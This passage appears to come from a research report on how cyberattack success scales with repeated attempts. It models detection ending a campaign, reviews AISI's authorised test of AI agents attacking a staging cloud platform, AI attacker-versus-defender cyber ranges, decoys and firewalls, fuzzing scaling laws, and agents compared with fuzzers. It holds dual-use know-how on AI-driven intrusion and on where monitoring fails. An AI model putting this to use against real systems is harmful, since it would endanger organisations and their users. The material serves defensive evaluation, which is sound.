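Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability d, for instance because staff notice it and block the attacker for good. The attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the campaign ends, and P is the probability that the attacker eventually succeeds.

The first attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − d), it fails without consequences, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance P. Therefore

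P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d) · P

and solving for P gives

P = s / (s + d − sd)

If the attacker makes at most k attempts, the chance of success is P multiplied by 1 − [(1 − s)(1 − d)]^k. For s = 0.08, this gives:

| d | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 57% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 54% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 39% | 46% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
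| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The first row represents a resettable target, and the last represents the single attempt that Wei and colleagues assume for stateful targets. Real services probably fall somewhere between. Even if each failure has only a 10% chance of being detected, the campaign usually ends before the attacker can make most of the later attempts.

The per-attempt success rate s therefore matters more on a live target. On a resettable target, doubling s from 0.08 to 0.16 roughly halves the number of runs needed. On a live target with d = 0.1, the same doubling raises the maximum overall chance of success from 47% to 66%, a level that no number of attempts at the old rate could reach.

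The formula assumes that s and d are the same for every attempt, that detection never comes in time to stop a successful attempt, and that a blocked attacker can't return. Changing these assumptions can move the ceiling a lot:

- If the defender can also interrupt an attempt before it succeeds, the ceiling falls from 47% to 42% at d = 0.1, and from 15% to 7% at d = 0.5.
- If an account locks permanently after exactly five failures, the chance of success is 34%. A constant d of 0.2, which also allows five failures on average, gives 30%.
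- If half of all targets have s = 0.16 and the other half can't be exploited, the average s is still 0.08, but the average ceiling at d = 0.1 is 33%.

The formula also covers only one target. At d = 0.5, an attacker has a 15% chance of succeeding against each target, but an 80% chance of succeeding against at least one of ten similar, independent targets. Detection therefore protects a single organisation much better than it protects a group.

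A rate limit slows the campaign without ending it. If the service allows one attempt per hour, the 28 attempts needed for a 90% chance of success at s = 0.08 take more than a day, which gives the defender more time to notice the failures or repair the flaw.

### AISI's test on its own cloud platform

There is little evidence about the size of d on real systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in 2026 in which the institute's staff used several models to attack a staging version of its research platform. The staging version is separate from production and contains no real data, but it has the same detection systems. The test assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

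The staff tried three methods. They had a model review the source code, ran a model as an autonomous agent in the staging environment, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The source-code review produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or not exploitable in practice. The other two methods found a flaw that gave an ordinary user access to other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and one model found the whole chain for less than £150 in tokens. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

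A basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced product, which scans the cloud environment and has a sensor on the machines, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic.

The result suggests that d depends heavily on the monitoring, and that good monitoring can detect repetition. But AISI doesn't report what share of the agent's actions the advanced product flagged, or how many false alarms it raises in normal use, so we can't calculate d from this test. Also, an alert ends a campaign only if someone acts on it in time.

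The test is also an example of a defender rehearsing on a copy of the production system. AISI says its findings applied equally to the production system, although the test disturbed no production users. An outside attacker would rarely have such an accurate copy.

### Cyber ranges with active defenders

AISI's cyber ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, so AISI said in April 2026 that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Its later range, Zero Energy, still had no human defenders who responded.

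In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into existing ranges. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on an organisation's own computers. On two simulated networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags. In two more complex scenarios, a company and a military intelligence exercise, the researchers counted the machines it took over.

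| Range | No defender | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 flags | 6 | 4 (one machine guarded) | 0 (all machines guarded) |
| Large network, 30 flags | 20 | 18–21 (one machine guarded) | 0 (all machines guarded) |
| Company, 13 machines | 6 and 11 (two sessions) | 11 (alias2-mini) | 6 (Opus 4.6) |
| Military, 15 machines | 3 to 16 (four sessions) | 0 (alias2-mini) | 0 (Opus 4.6) |

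(The 16 includes machines outside the original 15.)

According to the abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success to 0–55%, but that range excludes the weaker defences in the study's tables. With one machine guarded, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags on the large network, about as many as with no defender. With alias2-mini defending the company, the attacker took control of 11 of 13 machines (85%).

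The defenders achieved perfect results on the large network, but they blocked traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A real company could rarely defend itself this way, because its staff and customers would lose access too.

In the military scenario, the Opus defender noticed the attack within 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for about six more hours but never took over a machine. This nearly matches the formula's assumption that detection ends the campaign and makes the rest of the budget useless.

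In the company scenario, the attacker succeeded despite being detected. The defender recorded 6,192 attempts to guess passwords and blocked the attacker's address, but it had left the factory passwords on the monitoring system unchanged. The attacker used that system to take control of the network. The attacker needed about 12 hours, compared with about 4 in the best session without a defender.

Differences between the sessions weaken these comparisons. In both scenarios, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. The 16 machines in the military scenario took about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended sessions lasted about 7 and 5 hours. One undefended session of about 4 hours produced only 3 machines, so 3 against 0 is probably a fairer comparison than 16 against 0. In the company scenario, one undefended session ended with 6 machines, as many as with the Opus defender,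 although crashing workstations limited that session.

It is also unclear how much alias2-mini's own actions contributed to its successful defense in the military scenario. It set up firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls, and it watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the result mainly to existing protections, including strong passwords and limits on login attempts. But the undefended sessions presumably had the same protections, and the attacker got in each time. With one session per defender, chance may explain much of the difference.

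### Filters and decoys

Other studies test a single defence instead of an active defender. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) placed three known flaws behind web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests. Seven models had up to five attempts at each flaw, and none succeeded. These firewalls did not adapt to the attacker, and testers can reset them, so the experiment measures how much a filter lowers s, not the effect of detection. Even the filter's effect is hard to isolate, because the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved only 41% of the single-flaw tasks without a firewall. At that rate, it would fail three tasks in a row about 20% of the time.

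*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, is inconsistent about whether any model got past any of the three firewalls. According to the text, none did, but the table lists one success each for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1. The table is more likely to be right, because the overall scores only add up if these successes count, and the text closely repeats the conclusion of the 2025 study.

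Defenders can also plant decoys, such as fake machines or passwords that no legitimate user needs. In *Perry* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data from a simulated network in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them (ten for each of three decoy arrangements). If decoys made no difference, both successes would still fall in the trials without them about 6% of the time. Around 90% of the agent's commands went to the decoys, which is better evidence that they worked.

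Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of a decoy from that of ordinary repairs. A small local model tried to export records from a mock service that leaked its access key. It succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak, in none of 20 after the leak was removed, and in none of 20 when a decoy key replaced the leaked one. The decoy added no measurable protection because removing the leak, the service's only deliberate weakness, had already reduced success to zero. However, the decoy identified the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of the 20 sessions. In an earlier trial with both the leak and decoys present, a different model used the real key and ignored the decoys.

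Cutting off one agent doesn't necessarily end a campaign by several. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, three of five attacking agents used the planted key and lost access, while the other two could continue. None of the five got the records, but they were also requesting an address that didn't exist. Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. One that already had the correct key used the planted one instead and was blocked.

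Decoys can also mislead the attacker's verifier. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the defence sent confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application, where working attacks did not harm the real one. The attacking agent ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 110 runs with decoys, so an attacker who stops at the first apparent success would often stop with nothing of value. The defence substantially reduced successful attacks on the real system, but the study ran each task only once per configuration and did not show that redirecting attackers works better than blocking them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that agents can sometimes recognise decoys, so these results may not hold for attackers that expect decoys.

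## How fuzzing scales with machine time

A fuzzer feeds a program a vast number of generated inputs, often more than a thousand per second, and checks for crashes and other faults. Each attempt takes almost no compute, and nearly all of them fail. Testers can make any number of attempts because the program runs on their own computer, whereas a live service may block an attacker after a few failures. Researchers have measured how the results grow with machine time on hundreds of programs, so they know much more about how fuzzing scales than about how repeated agent runs scale.

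### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the program each input reaches and use this to choose what to try next. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, describe how this works in AFL, a widely used fuzzer:

1. AFL takes a saved input, called a seed, from a queue. It favours small seeds that run quickly.
2. It sets the number of variants to make from the seed. A seed that leads to new code gets more.
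3. It makes the variants through changes such as flipping bits, altering numbers or joining two seeds together.
4. It runs the program on each variant and records which branches the program takes.
5. If the program crashes, AFL saves the variant as evidence of a fault. If the variant reaches new code, AFL adds it to the queue as a new seed.
6. It returns to the first step and continues until the time runs out.

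Saving the inputs that reach new code can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a flaw lies behind a check for four specific bytes. Random guessing gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer can keep that input and work on the next byte. It then needs about 256 tries per byte, or around a thousand in total, plus any tries spent changing other parts of the input. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once.

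AFL uses only this feedback, not the source code or error messages, and it misses a flaw that corrupts memory without causing a crash. Testers therefore often build the program with a sanitizer. Sanitizers insert extra checks into the program to identify bugs and vulnerabilities (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing*). Fuzzing doesn't exploit the flaws it finds.

A black-box fuzzer uses no coverage feedback, so every input has the same chance of hitting a given flaw. This makes the mathematics much simpler.

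### Behaviours seen only once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to surveying insects in a rainforest. An ecologist catches many insects, identifies their species, and wants to know how many species are missing from the sample. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is whatever behaviour the tester cares about, such as the path the input takes through the program or the fault it triggers.

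Let p_i be the chance that an input shows behaviour i. After n inputs, the next one shows something new if it shows a behaviour that all n earlier inputs missed, and the chance of this is

U(n) = Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n

Nobody knows the p_i, but the tester can count f₁, the number of behaviours seen exactly once. Its expected value is the sum of n · p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives almost the same sum as U(n), so

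U(n) ≈ f₁ / n

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a fuzzer's next input shows a new behaviour is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. If a fuzzer has seen 50 behaviours exactly once after a million inputs, that chance is about 50/1,000,000, or 0.00005, so the next new behaviour should take about 20,000 inputs.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and calculated the estimate as the campaign went on.

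| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input shows a new path | 0.000007 | 0.0000008 |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The Good–Turing estimate correctly showed that the search had slowed down about tenfold between 12 and 24 hours. The time since the last new path, taken alone, would have suggested that the search was going better.

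Böhme also estimates the total number of paths that AFL could ever find from the number seen once and the number seen twice. This estimate is less reliable. The estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours, but AFL had already found 5,392 by the end of the week, more than the 24-hour estimate.

AFL found no crash in libjpeg-turbo that week. Böhme treats the Good–Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, since a new vulnerability would be a new behaviour. The limit is loose because most new paths are harmless. The rule of three, which gave upper bounds for agents that never succeeded, gives a limit about thirty times lower after 24 hours. Both limits apply only to inputs this fuzzer would generate, so an attacker who builds an input by hand could still trigger a flaw that AFL would almost never hit.

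Both calculations also assume that the chances p_i stay fixed, but in a coverage-guided fuzzer they change, because a new seed can make a whole region of the program reachable. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. The true figure was 83.3%. Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as campaigns went on. But Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, cite later work by Böhme and others which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in coverage-guided fuzzing.

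### The same flaws sooner, new flaws at exponential cost

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked what a tester gains from more machines. They used over four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs:

- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, with six hours per run and four runs each
- 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability, with six hours per run and 20 runs each
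- six other programs, with 96 hours per run and ten runs each, except that one program, libxml2, ran for 90 days

They fuzzed the last group with AFL and the others with LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer.

The researchers estimated the effect of adding machines from recorded times, without running the fuzzers on different numbers of machines. They assumed that twice as many machines try twice as many inputs per minute, and divided the recorded times accordingly. For example, they treated a six-hour run on one machine as equivalent to 45 minutes on eight.

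They concluded that more machines find the same flaws proportionally sooner, but that finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. The made-up figures below show how both can be true.

| Machines | Flaws found in 24 hours | Time to find the first 10 | Extra machines per additional flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 hours | – |
| 2 | 15 | 12 hours | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 hours | 0.4 |
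| 8 | 25 | 3 hours | 0.8 |

One machine finds ten flaws in a day. Eight machines find their first ten in three hours, but only 25 in a full day. Each doubling of the number of machines adds five flaws to the day's total, so finding 50 in a day would take 256 machines.

In the data, 512 machines cut the time to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash from almost six hours to under a minute, but this speedup follows directly from the method, which divides every recorded time by 512. That division is sound for a black-box fuzzer, because its inputs don't depend on each other, but for a coverage-guided fuzzer it requires every machine to receive every new seed immediately and without overhead.

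The exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find new flaws is an empirical finding, because it depends on how quickly discoveries slow down during a run. When Böhme and Falk plotted the additional discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines, the points lay close to a straight line. On the test suite, going from 1 machine to 32 in an eight-minute campaign found only about four more of the known vulnerabilities. Three of the six programs fuzzed with AFL gained even less from extra machines than a straight line would imply. In one, the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more branches in 45 minutes than eight did.

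The evidence is weaker for flaws than for coverage. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each run records at most one flaw, and the totals show only how many programs crashed. The OSS-Fuzz data cover only one to eight machines, a range of three doublings, over which many kinds of curve look straight. The 90-day run on libxml2 corresponds to 2,880 machines running for 45 minutes, and its line changed slope partway.

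### Why each doubling adds about the same number

The chance of finding a given flaw follows the earlier formula for independent runs, with inputs in place of runs. Doubling the number of machines roughly doubles this chance when it is small and adds almost nothing when it is close to 1.

As with agents and sets of targets, the total number of discoveries therefore depends on how p varies across flaws. Suppose a program has about five flaws that an input hits with a probability between one in a million and one in two million, five more between one in two million and one in four million, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the fuzzer should find roughly five more flaws. Böhme and Falk simulated a black-box fuzzer with probabilities spread like this over 32 halvings. The number of discoveries rose by a constant amount with each doubling when there were 1,000 flaws, but followed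 the S-shaped curve of a single target when there was only one.

If all flaws were equally hard to hit, the machine time needed to find more of them would not grow exponentially, and adding machines would be very worthwhile until the fuzzer had found most of them.

Böhme and Falk imagine a company that has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with another 100 times as many machines, 250 million in total, would find at most five further flaws in a month. They estimate that an attacker with only twice the company's machines would have about a 15% chance or less of finding a flaw. That seems too low. Five flaws per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 flaws per doubling, which would give such an attacker roughly an even chance of finding at least one. The 15% figure would be right for the chance of finding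 any particular one of the five.

### When a power law fits

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the slowdown with a power law for the rate of discovery:

R(t) = C · t^(−α)

Here t is the time spent searching, C sets the initial rate, and α determines how quickly the rate falls. The total number of discoveries between time 1 and time T is the integral of this rate, C · (T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), or C · ln T if α is exactly 1. With C = 1 and time in weeks, the totals are:

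| α | After 10 weeks | After 100 weeks | After 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 103.5 |

The total number of discoveries approaches a limit if α is above 1, with most discoveries coming early, and grows without limit if α is below 1. In the borderline case, α = 1, each tenfold increase in time adds the same number of discoveries, which is Böhme and Falk's result.

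Lohn and Jackson use values of α from earlier experiments, 2 to 4 for black-box fuzzing and about 0.4 for bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. In their model, the fuzzer finds flaws much faster at first but finds practically nothing after a few months, while people are still finding flaws ten years later. The fuzzer's starting rate is a rough guess, since they derived it from a ratio of distinct bugs to crashes, and many bugs are not vulnerabilities. The difference in α is plausible because a black-box fuzzer keeps making the same kinds of changes to the same seeds, while a bounty programme draws in people with different ideas. Coverage feedback probably explains why Böhme and Falk's fuzzers slowed down less than black-box ones, since each new seed gives the fuzzer a new place to search from.

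As with repeated runs of a model, the power law depends on targets ranging widely, from easy to find to extremely rare. Even then, it can fail at the start. Bug bounty programmes often receive a flood of reports in their first week, so Lohn and Jackson apply the law only from the second week. If the software doesn't change, a law with α of 1 or less must also break down eventually, because the number of flaws is finite.

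### How parallel fuzzers share and duplicate work

The simplest way to use several machines is to run a separate copy of the fuzzer on each, but the copies then rediscover the same branches and build similar queues. In a small experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that shared nothing scaled little better than 32 black-box fuzzers. The results were much better when the coverage-guided fuzzers shared one queue.

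In AFL's parallel mode, each copy regularly checks a common folder for seeds the others have saved. Every copy can then build on every discovery, but several may mutate the same seed at once and generate identical inputs. Some later systems divide the program's branches among the copies in advance, which reduces duplication but can leave some machines with too little useful work. In Zhou and colleagues' UniFuzz, a central scheduler removes duplicate seeds and sends out a new one whenever a machine requests work. On average, the machines spent only 0.4% of their time on this coordination.

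Zhou and colleagues compared UniFuzz with single-core AFL at equal total core-hours, using 12 programs and three runs each. UniFuzz found 9% more paths on average with 4 core-hours and 28% more with 128. They call this super-linear because 128 cores did more than 128 times the work of one, and suggest it may undermine Böhme and Falk's law.

Their explanation is that AFL doubles the number of variants of a seed when the seed leads to a new path. On a single core, only the first seed to reach a given path gets this increase. On many cores, several seeds can reach the same path at nearly the same time, and all of them get it. On the program readelf, UniFuzz applied this doubling 1,501 times, while single-core AFL applied it only 544 times. This suggests that AFL normally spends too little effort on promising seeds. A single core could imitate the parallel version by switching between seeds,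 so the gain probably comes from better allocation of effort, not from more cores.

Returns still diminished steeply. With 32 times as many core-hours, UniFuzz found only 1.3 to 4.6 times as many paths, depending on the program. However, for some programs the number of paths grew faster than Böhme and Falk's law allows. On freetype, a library that displays fonts, going from 4 to 8 core-hours added 335 paths, while going from 64 to 128 added 4,620. Single-core AFL's path count accelerated similarly on this program.

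Finding more paths doesn't necessarily mean finding more flaws. Neither UniFuzz nor AFL produced any crashes in freetype. In libcxx, UniFuzz recorded an average of 689 unique crashes, but Zhou and colleagues list only seven vulnerabilities there.

### Long campaigns at OSS-Fuzz

Google's OSS-Fuzz builds open-source projects and fuzzes them, usually once a day. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 other bugs by 2023, and that it covered 1,320 projects in August 2025. Each daily session lasts about ten minutes by default.

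Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects that OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed for at least a year. The fuzzers found a bug in 36% of the projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The rate first fell below 5% in the 26th session. After that it declined only slightly, with a median of 2.19%, although Shirai and colleagues followed it for more than 2,200 sessions. At one session a day, a rate of 2.19% means that the fuzzers find a bug in an average project in about eight sessions a year.

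The rate fell much more slowly than Böhme and Falk's law predicts for unchanged software. If it had fallen in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, it would have been about 1.4% in the 26th session and 0.04% in the thousandth. The decline was probably slower mainly because developers keep changing the code and adding new bugs. Shirai et al. and Kato et al. both cite an earlier study in which 77% of the bugs found by OSS-Fuzz came from recent changes. So the steady 2.19% doesn't show that a fuzzer can keep finding flaws in the same version of a program at the same rate for years.

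Across all projects, median coverage rose almost steadily with the number of sessions. This may partly reflect a change in which projects are counted, since only the older ones have thousands of sessions. Within individual projects, the correlation between coverage and the number of sessions ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, with a median of practically zero. In mbedtls, an encryption library, coverage fell steadily because the program grew while the fuzzers reached about the same number of lines.

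Some flaws go undetected for a long time despite this fuzzing. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which bugs took a median of 324 days to be fixed after they were introduced, although developers typically fixed them within two days of detection. Another study they cite found that OSS-Fuzz detects most regressions (faults introduced by a change to working code) within a week. These findings can both be true if the longer delays mostly involve bugs that are hard to reach or older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz.

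Fuzzing has diminishing returns on each program, so it matters where machine time is used. Kato and colleagues trained a model to predict on which days developers had introduced a vulnerability, and simulated extra fuzzing sessions on the days it rated riskiest. Their best strategy needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that ignored the predictions. These figures come from a simulation with 15 projects, so the savings in practice could be quite different.

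A tester who only wants to find as many flaws as possible should spread the effort over many programs. In the made-up example above, eight machines find 25 flaws a day in one program, but they would find 80 if spread over eight similar programs. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) fuzzed 5,467 programs from the Ubuntu operating system on a 30-core machine, for three days with each of two fuzzers. Each program got about 47 minutes of core time on average, and the fuzzers found 4,908 bugs in 675 of the programs, or more than one per core-hour. Giving more time to programs where coverage was still growing worked up to 30% better than giving every program the same amount.

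Spreading the effort doesn't help someone who needs a flaw in one particular program. In that case, Böhme and Falk recommend better fuzzers over more machines, and several practitioners they consulted agreed. One pointed out that a fuzzer that uses the format of valid inputs can reach more code with a fraction of the computing. In the made-up example, a method that doubled the chance of hitting every flaw would help as much as doubling the machines, which finds five more flaws a day. A method that raised every chance a thousandfold would equal about ten doublings, or 50 more flaws, if the program had that many.

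## Language-model agents compared with fuzzers

Böhme and Falk recommend better search methods over more machines, and an agent that reads source code might be one such method. A fuzzer reaches an unusual input through many small changes, while an agent can sometimes work it out from the code. But an agent run usually costs dollars and a fuzzer's attempt costs almost nothing, so the agent has to succeed far more often per attempt to be worth the price.

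| | Coverage-guided fuzzer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | One execution of the program on a generated input | One run, with many steps of reasoning and testing |
| Cost of an attempt | A tiny fraction of a cent | From under a dollar to several hundred dollars |
| Use of feedback | Inputs that reach new code become seeds for later inputs | The agent reads outputs and errors during a run, but a fresh run starts without them |
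| Correlation between attempts | Inputs descend from the same seeds | Runs share a model, and usually a prompt and harness |
| Flaws within reach | Mainly faults that crash the program or trigger a sanitizer | Also errors of logic that cause no crash |
| Verification | Automatic | Automatic for crashes and flags, otherwise by a person or another model |
| Result | An input that triggers a fault | A report, a triggering input or a working exploit |

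An agent run is more like a short fuzzing campaign than a single fuzzer input, because the agent can test many inputs in one run and learn from each.

Agents tend to repeat ideas when they aren't given a new starting point. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to search V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. A filter rejected 1–8% of the agent's ideas as repeats when each run started from a different old bug, and 19–27% when runs had no old bugs to start from. Changing the model may not add much variety. *PROBE* (2026) sorted ordinary software bugs into 33 types and found that the mix of types was similar across agents but quite different for humans. For example, bugs that appear only in a specific environment made up 10.8% of the humans' finds and 4.7% of the agents'. Fuzzers that use a model to change their inputs have a similar problem, and *Semantic-Aware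 Fuzzing* (2025) tracks the share of duplicate answers because repeats reduce the variety of inputs.

Agents can find logic errors, which is an advantage over fuzzers, but these errors are harder to verify than memory errors. For memory errors, agents can use the same sanitizers as fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox from Claude Opus 4.6 were real, and they credit this kind of check. They say this nearly perfect check is unavailable for logic errors because the program never does anything obviously forbidden. Crashes can also be misleading evidence of a bug. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested fuzzers on PDF readers and measured code coverage in separate runs, because the measuring tool could itself cause crashes.

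### Two curves from one search

Pass@k covers a fixed list of tasks, so it can't exceed 100%, and a run that finds a flaw other than the intended one usually counts as a failure. The fuzzing curve instead counts the distinct flaws that n machines find in a fixed time. Nobody lists these flaws beforehand, so the maximum is unknown.

The same search can look very different on the two curves. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. One attempt finds the easiest with probability 1/2 and the second easiest with probability 1/4, and the probability keeps halving with each harder flaw. A benchmark designer knows only the ten easiest and makes each one a task.

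| Attempts | Share of the ten tasks solved | Flaws found among all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 128 | 72% | 7.3 |
| 1,024 | 95% | 10.3 |
| 8,192 | 100% | 13.3 |

Judging by the benchmark, attempts after the first thousand are nearly useless, but in the program each doubling of attempts still finds about one more flaw. A fuzzer therefore doesn't necessarily scale better than an agent just because its curve rises steadily while the agent's pass@k curve flattens.

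### Big Sleep and SQLite

Google Project Zero (2024) describes an early case in which an agent found a flaw that fuzzers had missed. The agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and removed the trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the description and the altered code, and asked it to look for related unfixed problems.

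One run with Gemini 1.5 Pro found a memory error in SQLite that an attacker could probably exploit. The agent first tried a test from the code change, which failed because the program lacked a component the test needed. It then looked for a built-in component to use instead and caused a crash, although from a slightly different flaw than the one it was trying to trigger. The agent did not build an exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

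Fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because of their setup. The OSS-Fuzz version of SQLite left out the affected component, and another fuzzing program contained an older copy of the code without the flaw. The team therefore checked that the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords and ran AFL on the program the agent had used. AFL did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. The team also tried adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, and concluded that fuzzing would find the flaw quickly only with a starting input very close to the one that causes the crash.

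This is good evidence that code coverage was a poor guide to this particular flaw, but it doesn't show that Big Sleep was the better search method. The team didn't report how many runs failed or what they cost, and it chose this flaw for the test because the agent had already found it. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, since the program rejects most of the queries AFL alters as invalid. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective.

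### The AI Cyber Challenge

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge provides a better comparison because the organisers planted flaws before the search began. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held it in August 2025. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source software written in C and Java. Each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. They had to produce inputs that triggered the flaws and write patches, but they did not have to write exploits.

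Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped organise the contest. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted flaws, but DARPA also says the teams found 86%, which fits the total of 63 in a later analysis.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the 63 flaws fuzzing alone could find. They ran parallel fuzzers three times for up to six hours, with 16 cores on each entry point that led to a planted flaw, and used 8,906 CPU-hours in total.

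| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by fuzzing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the competing systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The fuzzers did well on C and badly on Java, where inputs often have to meet complicated rules and the default seeds were worse. Many of the 22 flaws that only the competing systems found required an input in a complex format, or one that remained valid after the program decoded or decompressed it, and a model can find these requirements by reading the code. The two C flaws that neither method found involved cryptographic calculations, which models tend to get wrong without tools.

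The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The fuzzers searched only entry points that led to a planted flaw, while the systems had to search every entry point and also write patches. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges that gave the systems a list of recent code changes, which ordinary fuzzers don't use. The organisers had also made some of the C flaws easy to fuzz, to test patching.

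Zhang and colleagues attribute the 22 extra flaws mainly to language models, because nearly all the systems also used parallel fuzzing. FuzzingBrain, which used only parallel fuzzing and models to find flaws, still found several that the fuzzers had missed. The argument is reasonable, but rerunning the systems with their models switched off would test it more directly. Several of the researchers also come from institutions that competed.

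The scores for triggering flaws show that a system could do well without relying heavily on agents. BugBuster, which mainly used fuzzing and had models write seeds, scored 70.1 points, close to the 79.6 of the winner, Atlantis. RoboDuck, which the security company Theori built around agents, scored 54.3 but was the best on Java. RoboDuck's leader told reporters that the system would still work without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. But RoboDuck stopped working partway through the contest, so its lower total doesn't show that its method was worse.

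Some systems also threw away correct results. One planted flaw caused a crash only the second time the same input was run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran the input once, got no crash and rejected it.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Nobody knows how many such flaws the software contains, so a success rate can be calculated only for the planted ones.

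### Models that help a fuzzer

Most of the competing systems passed results between models and fuzzers in at least one direction. A model's failed input can still be a useful seed for a fuzzer, because it may need only small changes to trigger a flaw. A fuzzer can also show the model which parts of the program its inputs have not yet reached.

A model can also help before fuzzing starts. Google (2024) used models to write fuzz targets, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code under test. The company counts a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL as one of the first that language models discovered in critical software, although the fuzzer does the searching in this method.

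*SeedSmith* (2026) measures the effect of model-written seeds on 23 known bugs. In 24 hours, four fuzzers together triggered 20 of the bugs with default seeds and 22 with the model's seeds. The gain in speed was sometimes much larger. The fuzzer AFL++ triggered one bug in 13 minutes instead of 12.6 hours. For five bugs, the model's seed caused the crash before the fuzzer had changed anything, so the fuzzer only confirmed the bug. Because the bugs were known, the model might have memorized some of them in training.

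*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) reports that a successor to the competition system detected 36 of 40 competition flaws. If these are the 40 C flaws, fuzzing alone had already found 30 of them. The paper also reports 41 new flaws in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. The projects' maintainers have confirmed 26 of these flaws.

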